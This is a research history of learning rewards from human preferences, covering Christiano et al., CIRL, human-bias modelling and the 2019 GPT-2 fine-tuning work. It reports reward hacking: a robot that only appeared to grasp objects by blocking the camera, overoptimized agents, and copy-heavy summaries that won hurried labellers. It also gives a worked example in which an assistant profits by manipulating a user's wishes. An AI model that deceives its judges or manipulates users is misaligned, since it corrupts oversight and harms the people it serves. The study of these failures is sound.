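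People judge whole clips, but the reward model learns to score single steps. If clips with a missed ball keep losing comparisons, the model can easily reduce its training loss by giving low scores to the moments of the miss. The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total scores, so adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the result. The team therefore rescaled the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

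This part of the method has changed little. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from preferences, presents the same formula and loss as the standard framework.

### A human model in one line

The Bradley-Terry formula is itself a very simple human model, the Boltzmann-rational rule from the kitchen experiments applied to a choice between two clips. In this model, the person adds up the hidden rewards in each clip, regardless of when they occur, and is more likely to pick the clip with the larger total. The formula does not predict how she would play the game herself or how she would respond if the agent behaved differently.

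Christiano and colleagues added one human weakness, a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a direct follow-up, wrote the adjusted prediction as

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

In the Pong example, this lowers the prediction only from 0.73 to 0.71, but it has a much larger effect when the model is confident. Suppose one clip's total is 10 points higher and the person clicks the other by accident. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10, and training pushes at almost full strength to reverse a correct ranking. With the allowance, the loss is 3, and the push is less than a thousandth as strong.

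Since a random answer is right half the time, the allowance amounts to 5 per cent wrong answers on obvious pairs. Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. In simulations, errors at that rate had little effect on performance in most games but greatly reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

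Other studies suggest that a model this small has drawbacks. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated judges that were each imperfect in one way. For example, one gave more weight to the end of a clip, and another chose the wrong clip 10 per cent of the time. The researchers tested a newer method and their own version of the 2017 method. Both learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often did poorly when answers could be wrong. A related correction called label smoothing did not help.

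The formula also doesn't account for the agent misleading the judge. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth, which was easier than correcting the model of how judges chose.

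### What the separation saved

*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), described the system as one that "separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour". This separation let the team use existing learning algorithms almost unchanged. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each policy update; PPO came out a month after the announcement. The team chose these types of algorithms because they cope well with a reward that changes during training. They kept the settings that worked for ordinary rewards, except for one TRPO setting that encourages the policy to try varied actions.

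The savings in human time were large. A typical Atari run used 5,500 comparisons between two 25-step clips, so people saw 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated the cost of a run in a footnote. A rented machine with one graphics card cost about $700 a month, or about $25 for a day of training. About 5,000 labels took five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Watching all 926 hours at the same wage would have cost about $6,700. Labour and computing now cost about the same, and the paper concluded that further reductions in labelling would bring diminishing returns.

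The agents' performance varied by task. In the robotics tests, they never saw the true reward, which the researchers kept for evaluation. With 700 human labels, they nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 labels from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than those agents. The researchers suggested that the learned reward may have guided the agents better because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

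The Atari results were more mixed. With simulated judges, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. On Q\*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The human results also come from a single run per task, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs.

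The method was most useful where no reward function existed. With about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the judge's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips. Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience, much faster than real time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and found the resulting backflip much less elegant.

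A year later, several of the same researchers set out the case for separation more generally. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gave these reasons:

- Users don't have to judge every interaction.
- Users don't have to work out which earlier action caused a good result, because the learning algorithm does that.
- Developers can replace the agent with a more capable one and keep the rest of the setup.
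- Developers can check the reward model and the policy for faults separately.

Ibarz and colleagues put the last two into practice. They replaced A2C with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Overall success was comparable, but scores on individual games varied widely. The new agent scored 1,600 to the old one's 0 on the racing game Enduro, but 3,000 to the old one's 10,000 on BeamRider. To look for faults, they plotted the learned reward against the true game score. In several games where human labels had produced weak agents, the plots showed that the reward model itself was wrong.

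They also tried having the policy and the reward model share some of their weights (the numbers a network learns), which might have saved effort because both have to learn to interpret the same screen. Sharing weights, or copying them from the policy to the reward model, made training unstable. The experiment covered one set of games and one design, but it gave engineers a practical reason to keep the networks separate.

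### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. For example, they replaced clips with single frames, or trained one reward model instead of averaging several. The most revealing test kept almost the same number of labels but collected them all at the beginning, from the untrained policy. The Atari version used 5,000 simulated labels.

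The results were poor and sometimes strange. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A random player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably gave the reward model many examples of losing and few of winning. The authors gave a more general explanation. As a policy learns, it reaches situations absent from its early play. A reward model trained only on that early play captures part of the true reward, and maximising this part can lead to bad behaviour. They concluded that human feedback generally needs to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning.

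Better coverage at the start does not fully solve the problem. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. These models had learned from up to 6,800 labels collected throughout training. No new agent did significantly better than the originals, even though having a good reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed, a pattern that later researchers called overoptimization.

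The difference was that nobody was correcting the reward model any more. While labelling continues, a judge sees a new exploit as soon as it becomes common and rates it poorly, and the next update teaches the reward model to stop rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily with live feedback too. So the reward model and the policy could be separate networks with separate training routines, but the reward model still needed labels on the policy's current behaviour.

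Training therefore depended on when people labelled clips. On one robotics task, progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule. But the feedback did not have to be continuous. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or roughly 40 rounds per run. Lee and colleagues compared schedules that spread the same number of questions evenly, put more of them early or put more of them late, and found no large difference on most tasks. From 2019, developers of language models tested how much further they could space out the rounds.

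Collecting labels once can work if the data are varied and the policy stays close to them. *OPRIDE* (2026) describes a method that starts from a fixed collection of past behaviour, asks for comparisons within it, scores the whole collection with the resulting reward model and only then trains a policy on it. On simulated robot-arm tasks, about ten comparisons were usually enough for reasonable performance. Algorithms that learn from a fixed collection typically discourage actions that the data do not cover. In the Pong experiment, by contrast, the policy kept generating new situations, and a policy that explores freely can move beyond what its judges have seen.

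### How much of an assistance game it is

Christiano and colleagues remark in the paper's review of related work that this method is a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. The version published in the conference proceedings does not contain this remark.

The claim is reasonable as a description of the problem. CIRL allows any set of human actions, including "left", "right", "tie" and "can't tell". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy maximises the average of the rewards that are still possible under its belief. Christiano and colleagues similarly trained their policy on the average of several reward models.

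But the 2017 method does not solve the assistance game. The policy's only input is what happens in the video game or robot simulation, so it cannot use the judge's answers to update a belief. It also has no action for asking a question. Maria's assistant could weigh the value of an answer against the annoyance of asking, but here the developers set the number of questions in advance.

A separate routine chose which pairs of clips to show, picking those on which several reward models disagreed most. It did not calculate how much an answer would improve later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and wrote that the choice should ideally depend on the expected value of the information. In some tasks, the routine made performance worse. Ibarz and colleagues later replaced it with random selection, while Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs helped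 on a four-legged robot.

In an optimal CIRL solution, the human chooses actions partly to teach the agent, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula treats each answer as a plain report of which clip is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned designers to expect people to depart from such assumptions to communicate better. Some judges did so in Enduro, where contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, which helped the agent learn a skill it rarely discovered by chance. The agent outperformed the same algorithm trained on the real score.

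In the follow-up experiments, the same habit caused problems. The judge of Montezuma's Revenge punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and so sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. An assistant that modelled its judge as a teacher might have recognised these answers as hints, but the reward model could only treat them as part of the goal.

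Later papers describe the relationship differently. Leike and colleagues called CIRL a formal model of reward modelling that leaves out important details, such as where a good starting distribution over rewards would come from. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. These descriptions are compatible if CIRL is the problem and RLHF is one approximate way to handle it, an interpretation that theorists made more precise from 2020 onwards. The 2017 paper says it learns a separate reward to save human time, and does not mention the difficulty of solving assistance games as a reason.

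## 2017 to 2023: The model of the human that assistance requires

In the kitchen games, the researchers programmed the simulated human's behaviour, including her mistakes, so they could give the planner a correct description of her. A developer who wants to help a real person needs another way to get such a description. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers tried to deduce it from behaviour, learn it from recordings, and work it out while helping.

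### What the solver needs before it starts

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* sets out the requirements for an assistant that advises someone planning a day trip among 100 sights. Developers must supply the rules of the task, a set of possible rewards and a prior (starting probabilities for those rewards). They must also predict what the person will do in any situation, after any piece of advice, for every reward in the set. In this example, each reward specifies which of 20 topics interest the person and her tolerance for admission prices.

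The simulated person first thinks of her own next change to the trip, and is more likely to think of a good change than a bad one. Then she hears the assistant's suggestion and either switches to it or keeps her own idea. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that she switches, but its inputs are much harder to obtain here than for a preference comparison. The researchers also built a rival assistant that asked people which of two complete trips they preferred, and it only had to score both trips to predict an answer. To predict a reaction to advice, the program had to search through the changes the person might be considering, up to three ahead, and repeat the search for each reward she might have.

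Developers of a reward model also restrict the possible rewards to those their network can represent, but they don't have to list them or give each one a probability. They don't have to predict how people will react to advice either, because a labeller only judges finished text.

### Why watching people is not enough

The obvious way to get a human model is to watch the person for long enough. Suppose Maria's assistant has done so and can now predict every edit she will ever make. She always deletes formal greetings. At least three explanations fit:

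- She wants a casual tone and edits sensibly.
- She wants a formal tone and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- She doesn't care about tone and deletes greetings out of habit.

The two explanations predict the same edits in every future email, so further observation can't show which is correct. But if the first is correct, the assistant should drop the greeting, and if the second is correct, it should keep the greeting and stop her from deleting it.

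Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all her biases. An observer who knows her policy $\pi$ exactly can conclude only that $p(R) = \pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, because every reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns $\pi$.

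When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than $\pi$ itself. The "habit" explanation is hardly longer than that, because it is just $\pi$ and an instruction to ignore the goal. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with both the planner and the reward reversed, which adds almost nothing to its length. A preference for short programs therefore favours the habit explanation and cannot separate the sensible explanation of Maria's behaviour from the perverse one.

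Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without a proof, that the sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it has to record how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for something, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They think an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that these cannot come from the observations. People must already share such assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree.

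The argument applies to preference comparisons too. A labeller who always picked the reply she disliked would produce the same data as a labeller with the opposite taste who picked the reply she liked. RLHF deals with this by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer, which is plausible when someone is comparing two finished replies. An assistance game needs an assumption that covers everything a person does while she works, and it is much less safe to infer that she wanted whatever she did.

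### Learning the biases from data

A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that treats her as rational apart from random slips might infer that she enjoys working through the night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to motivate a different approach, in which a neural network learns how the person plans.

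Their network took a map and a reward and returned a policy. Once it had learned to imitate someone's planning, the researchers could hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In the first case, they knew the true reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, so they could learn the planner from those and infer the reward in the other 1,000. In the second case, they knew no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

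The simulated people moved through mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven of the squares. Some people were perfectly rational, while others overvalued the present, looked only a few steps ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also came in a version that made random mistakes, for 12 in all. The score is the reward earned by acting optimally on the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum.

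| How the program models the person | Average, all 12 types | Rational person | Rational apart from random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes she is optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes random mistakes | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner, assumes she is near-optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

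Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the second version earned about zero when it did not start from optimal planning, as the impossibility result would suggest. The researchers stressed the last row, where the person was rational. There, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the learned planners about 87 per cent. They concluded that using a network lost much more reward than learning biases gained.

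The same figures can also be read less pessimistically. The exact planner did badly overall because it could not handle random mistakes, but it still scored between 87 and 99 per cent when the simulated people had a systematic bias and made no random mistakes. In these mazes a biased person usually ended up on the best square anyway, and an assistant mostly needs to know which square that is. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real people, who do not supply 8,000 demonstrations and may have different biases in different tasks.

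Shah later told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he no longer held his original motive for the work, which was to find the one correct goal to give a superintelligent system. He had also come to accept much of the case for the simple Boltzmann model. He said that a human model has to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions higher, and that the Boltzmann model does both. Its weakness is that it treats a mistake someone makes every time as something they want.

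### Training a partner on recorded play

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) removed the hidden goal and kept only the problem of predicting a partner. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. Both know the goal, and both earn 20 points per soup.

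Programs had already reached expert level in competitive games by practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why this may fail in cooperation. The program chooses its moves as if the human will play perfectly. In a competitive game, it picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human blunders. In a cooperative game, it picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but both get 1, the worst result available, if the partner does something else.

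The team recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchen layouts, about 16 games per layout, and trained a network to imitate them, a technique called behaviour cloning. They then used PPO to train an agent as an approximate best response to this cloned player. Two other kinds of agent trained only with programs, one with a copy of itself and the other with a small population of other agents.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each with one kind of agent. The partner trained on the cloned human scored higher than both alternatives in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage was significant over both the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some layouts it did better with a person than two people did together. The analysis left out 41 games in which people mostly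 got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the self-trained agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The agents trained without people learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people who walked the other way until those people gave up. In another kitchen, the self-trained agent used only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

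The benefit was smaller with real people than with the second cloned player that the researchers had used as a stand-in. They suspected that people learned to work around a stubborn agent, which a clone cannot do. The cloned model also predicted people very badly in two layouts, and the partner did worse there. An exact planner was more fragile than PPO. It did well when it planned for the same clone it played with, but when it planned for one clone and played with the other, the pair got stuck in loops and sometimes earned almost no reward.

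Each layout needed its own recordings and its own clone. Carroll and colleagues suggested, as one alternative, training with many inaccurate human models that together cover the range of what people do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a partner prepared for many different ways of playing. Of the four agents paired with 25 ordinary users in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one to beat the average score those users reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

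But training an assistant with partners who play in different ways does not prepare it for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An AI partner trained with a varied pool of agents, all playing for the standard score, ignored her choice and added onions to her tomato soup, which made it worthless. The researchers concluded that the pool must also include players with unusual preferences, which means someone has to think of those preferences before training.

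### People who are still finding out what they want

In every human model so far, the person knows her own goal. In June 2017, Lawrence Chan, then an intern at the University of California, Berkeley, began working on the case where she does not. The resulting paper appeared in January 2019 and was much narrower than the project he had started. Reviewers had rejected an earlier, more general version, partly because it had few results beyond toy examples.

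*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adapted a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machine arms with unknown payouts. In the paper's version, the human names the arm she would like, and the assistant pulls that arm or a different one. Only the human sees whether it paid, so the assistant has to infer the payouts from what she asks for next.

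Maria might write to Dr Weber once in a casual tone, get a curt reply because he is busy, and go back to formal emails. An assistant that treats her choice as a settled preference will draft formal emails from then on, and neither it nor Maria will find out that he usually likes casual ones. Chan and colleagues proved that a human and an assistant can settle on the wrong arm forever in this way if the human always asks for the arm that has done best so far and the assistant always pulls the arm she has asked for most. An assistant that models how she learns can try the other arm a few more times.

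When the human is still learning her own goal, the assistant has much more hidden information to track. Her actions depend on what she currently believes about her goal, so the assistant needs a belief about her belief. The experiments used four arms and 50 pulls. The assistant knows how often it pulled each arm but not how often each one produced a win. If the pulls were spread evenly, she could have seen any of over 33,000 combinations of win counts by the end, and a planner has to consider how the probability of each combination would change after every possible next move.

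Chan recalled in 2026 that the POMDP solvers of the time, which track such a belief explicitly, scaled very poorly as the hidden information grew. The team had also ruled out planning by simulation at every move as too slow for large experiments. So it used PPO to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, over 100 rounds of 5,000 simulated games. The network learned to respond to the sequence of requests as if it had a belief, though it never calculated one. Chan also ran a conventional solver for hours on some of the small problems to confirm that PPO had found optimal policies.

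That avoided the planning problem by using the same algorithm that labs would later use for RLHF. But the network has to train for 25 million steps with a simulated person, and it learns to help that simulated person. The team tested what happens when the person it then helps behaves differently. The figures below are the changes in total reward over 50 pulls compared with the human playing alone.

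| How the human actually chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant thinks she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the arm that has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| At random, weighted by the chance that an arm is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |

With the wrong model, three of these four people would have been better off without an assistant. An assistant that assumed the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. Someone who usually picked the best arm so far lost about 2.2 points when the assistant assumed either of the last two strategies. But an assistant trained for that person's strategy helped all four.

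The person who stays after a win and switches after a loss plays badly alone, because she keeps abandoning good arms. With the right assistant she did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy, since the assistant could infer from each request exactly what reward the last pull had given. Chan returned to this effect with Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan in *Human irrationality* (2021). In one of their examples, a rational person stays away from a hole whatever she wants, so an observer learns nothing about her goal. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows where it is. Biases can therefore make a person easier to help, if the assistant models them correctly.

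In 2026, Chan thought that hardly anyone in AI safety had built on the bandit paper. Some work outside the field did, such as *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), which extended the set-up to people who avoid risk. Chan thought assistance games in general were neglected because they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and because the cruder method of fitting a reward model and training against it had become the default by 2022. He also thought that the formalisms had not been very productive as theory. He said his own paper showed why human learning matters but not how to build that into a practical method, and that data from real people would have made it stronger.

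These are one researcher's inferences, years later, about why a field moved on. His second reason would still hold with unlimited computing power, which is evidence that tractability alone doesn't explain the labs' choice. That reason is also easier to dispute than his first. Theorists were still proving new results in 2026, when Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

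### Inferring the bias while helping

De Peuter and Kaski partly addressed the modelling problem in their day-trip paper. They point out that earlier assistance methods assumed the assistant knew everything about the person's behaviour except her reward. Their assistant treats her biases as unknown too, and updates its beliefs about her reward and her biases each time she accepts or rejects a suggestion. A suggestion is then worth making partly for what the assistant learns from her response, if different kinds of people would respond to it differently.

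About half of the simulated day-trippers had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that inferred who had the bias from their reactions did significantly better, after 11 interactions, than one that assumed nobody had it or one that assumed everybody did. It was also compared with a small decoupled pipeline, which asked each day-tripper up to 30 well-chosen comparison questions and then planned the trip without them. The advising assistant produced significantly better trips than the pipeline from 18 interactions onwards, and a version that could also change the trip directly was ahead from the eighth.

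In a second task, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make. They earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched them for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over with perfect knowledge of the reward earned 187.6.

The assistant's day-trip advantage probably came mainly from the person's freedom to ignore bad advice, whereas a program that changes the trip itself carries out its own mistakes. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* does not attribute most of the advantage to better inference, since the assistant's estimates of the reward were only slightly more accurate than those of the alternatives. The freedom to ignore advice matters because the estimates were often poor. Twenty yes-or-no interests allow over a million combinations, and the assistant tracked only 1,024 candidate people, so it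 tended to become confident in a wrong answer late in the task.

The approach also leaves part of the original burden with the developer. She no longer has to know which bias a person has, but she still has to list the biases people might have, describe how each one changes their choices and assign starting probabilities. That list is the normative assumption in the terms of the impossibility result. The simulated people behaved as the list described, so the experiments did not test what happens when the human model is wrong. Choosing each piece of advice took 750,000 rounds of simulated planning. Larger human models came only later, with Laidlaw and colleagues' work in Minecraft and with language models that played the user.

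An accurate human model is also dangerous, because the assistant can use it to work out how to change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann work through a case that fits Maria. Suppose helping her as she is would be worth 10. The assistant could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide, which would be worth 9 by her present wishes and 200 by the new ones. If the assistant assigns a 1 per cent probability to the new wishes having been hers all along, it expects $0.01 \times 200 + 0.99 \times 9 = 10.91$ from manipulating her, more than it expects from helping.

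## 2019 to 2020: From live labelling to labelling in batches

While some researchers were learning to predict how people act, OpenAI applied the decoupled pipeline to language. It could keep the simple human model of 2017 because labellers only had to pick the best of several texts. The difficulties were in the engineering. The first version collected labels, fitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, and the team concluded that these steps should alternate.

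In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book in a happy style or a vividly descriptive one. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

### A policy that could already write

The 2017 agents started from random play, but GPT-2 could write fluent English before anyone judged its output, because it had been pretrained to predict the next word across a large collection of text. The team used one copy of GPT-2 as the policy and another as the reward model, which had a new final layer that outputs a single score for a whole text instead of predicting words.

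Labellers from the company Scale AI saw an input $x$, such as a Reddit post, with four outputs, and picked the best. Asking about four at once made better use of the time they spent reading $x$. The reward model $r$ predicts that they pick output $y_b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to four. PPO then trained the policy on two million outputs scored by the reward model.

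The reward model learned from at most 60,000 labels, far fewer examples than the policy trained on. The team tried several times to combine the reward model and the policy in one network, which might have saved computation and made the reward model harder to exploit. These attempts failed because of the imbalance in data. To keep the network good at both jobs, the team had to train it on the few labels many times, and it overfitted, meaning it fitted those particular labels instead of learning what they had in common.

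### The penalty for drifting

A policy that pursues the score alone can forget how to write. When the team trained GPT-2 to please a program that rates how positive a text is, with nothing to hold it back, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The team therefore trained the policy on a modified reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

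Here $\rho$ is the original language model, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

If the original model would write a certain summary once in 1,000 attempts and the policy now writes it once in 10, the penalty is $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. That is 0.46 at the $\beta$ of 0.1 used for news articles and 0.14 at the 0.03 used for Reddit posts. The team had rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, so 0.46 is a substantial deduction.

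The policy that earns the most under this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy shifts the original model's probabilities towards outputs with high scores. If the original model finds two summaries equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher, the best policy writes the higher-scoring one about seven times as often when $\beta$ is 0.1, and nearly 800 times as often when $\beta$ is 0.03.

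Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy near text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the two style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The idea was a few years old. *Sequence Tutor* describes training a new sequence model to earn reward while it stays close to a pretrained one. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied a KL penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their chatbots learned from a fixed collection of conversations. A standard learning algorithm tends to overrate replies that such data do not cover, because it cannot try them out and correct its estimates. The penalty favours replies that are likely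 under the pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues took the reward from how people reacted, such as how long they kept chatting, because they thought that asking users to press a button for every good reply would not scale.

### Live labels against labels gathered once

Ziegler and colleagues compared two schedules. In offline collection, labellers judged only the original GPT-2's outputs, before policy training began. In online collection, they judged the current policy's outputs throughout training. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for the labellers and paused PPO whenever the labels fell behind schedule. It retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time starting again from GPT-2 and using all the labels so far. The schedule required three quarters of the labels planned for the training period to be in by the middle of a run.

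The table shows how often labellers preferred the trained policy to the original GPT-2, and how often they preferred a policy trained with online labels to one trained with the same number of offline labels.

| Task | Labels | Trained policy preferred to GPT-2 | Online preferred to offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuation | 5,000 | 88% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 86% | 52% |
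| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 96% | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 91% | 65% |

For the style tasks, 5,000 labels gathered once were enough. Raising the number to 20,000 made little difference, and live labelling did not improve the results. Summarization needed 60,000 labels, and the policies trained offline were often inaccurate, so the team concluded that live labelling was necessary for the best results.

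The evidence for that conclusion is thinner than the table suggests. The policy with 60,000 online labels beat its offline counterpart on Reddit posts, but it lost to a policy with 30,000 online labels, winning only 40 per cent of comparisons. The team blamed noise, and noted that training runs vary a lot and are expensive to repeat with people. One pair of runs per task cannot show how much of a 64 per cent win rate comes from the schedule. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for the same comparison.)

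### Three jobs in one running system

After the experiments, the team called online collection "hard" and described three problems:

- Software: the system interleaved data gathering, reward model training and policy training across many machines. It was much more complicated than three separate programs, which slowed development, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.
- Debugging: the team could rarely work on one part alone. To find a fault, researchers often had to switch to offline training, for example by running the reward model separately, and then switch back until the next fault.
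- Label quality: the labels had to come back fast, which made checking them difficult. Scale AI could identify a careless worker only after some of that person's answers had gone into the reward model, and the team often noticed a fall in quality only after a run had ended.

OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* gives the usual delay between the model writing a sample and the team receiving its label as about 30 minutes. Scale AI had to do substantial work to run its quality checks that quickly. Its main check was to mix in questions whose answers trusted labellers had already agreed on, and to remove workers who got them wrong. These questions used outputs from the original GPT-2, so they looked like the others at the start of training. As the policy changed, workers could tell them apart, which made the check less reliable.

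Agreement was low even though the researchers had supplied instructions and examples. Two labellers guessing at random would choose the same option out of four 25 per cent of the time. The actual labellers did so 38 per cent of the time on happy continuations and 46 per cent on Reddit summaries. Two of the researchers agreed just over 60 per cent of the time.

The trained summarisation policies mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71 per cent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 per cent from news articles. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people in 96 and 84 per cent of cases respectively. The researchers disagreed, and thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. Copying does keep a summary truthful. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. But copying is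 also quick to spot, and the researchers suspected that labellers in a hurry picked whatever was copied.

Ziegler and colleagues said they missed this habit because online collection made quality control harder. Their instructions were probably also at fault, since they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Live labelling left the team little time to notice and fix this omission, though it was not the cause.

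In another failure, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English while seeking the lowest scores it could get. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Training continued overnight while the researchers slept. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt the production line.

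### Taking turns

Ziegler and colleagues recommended a "middle ground", batched collection:

1. Collect a large batch of labels on the pretrained model's outputs.
2. Train the reward model on this batch and freeze it.
3. Train the policy against the frozen reward model.
4. Collect a new batch on the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and repeat.

Labellers can then take days over a batch, and researchers can check the answers before any of them affects training. Human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers, so the repeated retraining uses little data and takes little compute.

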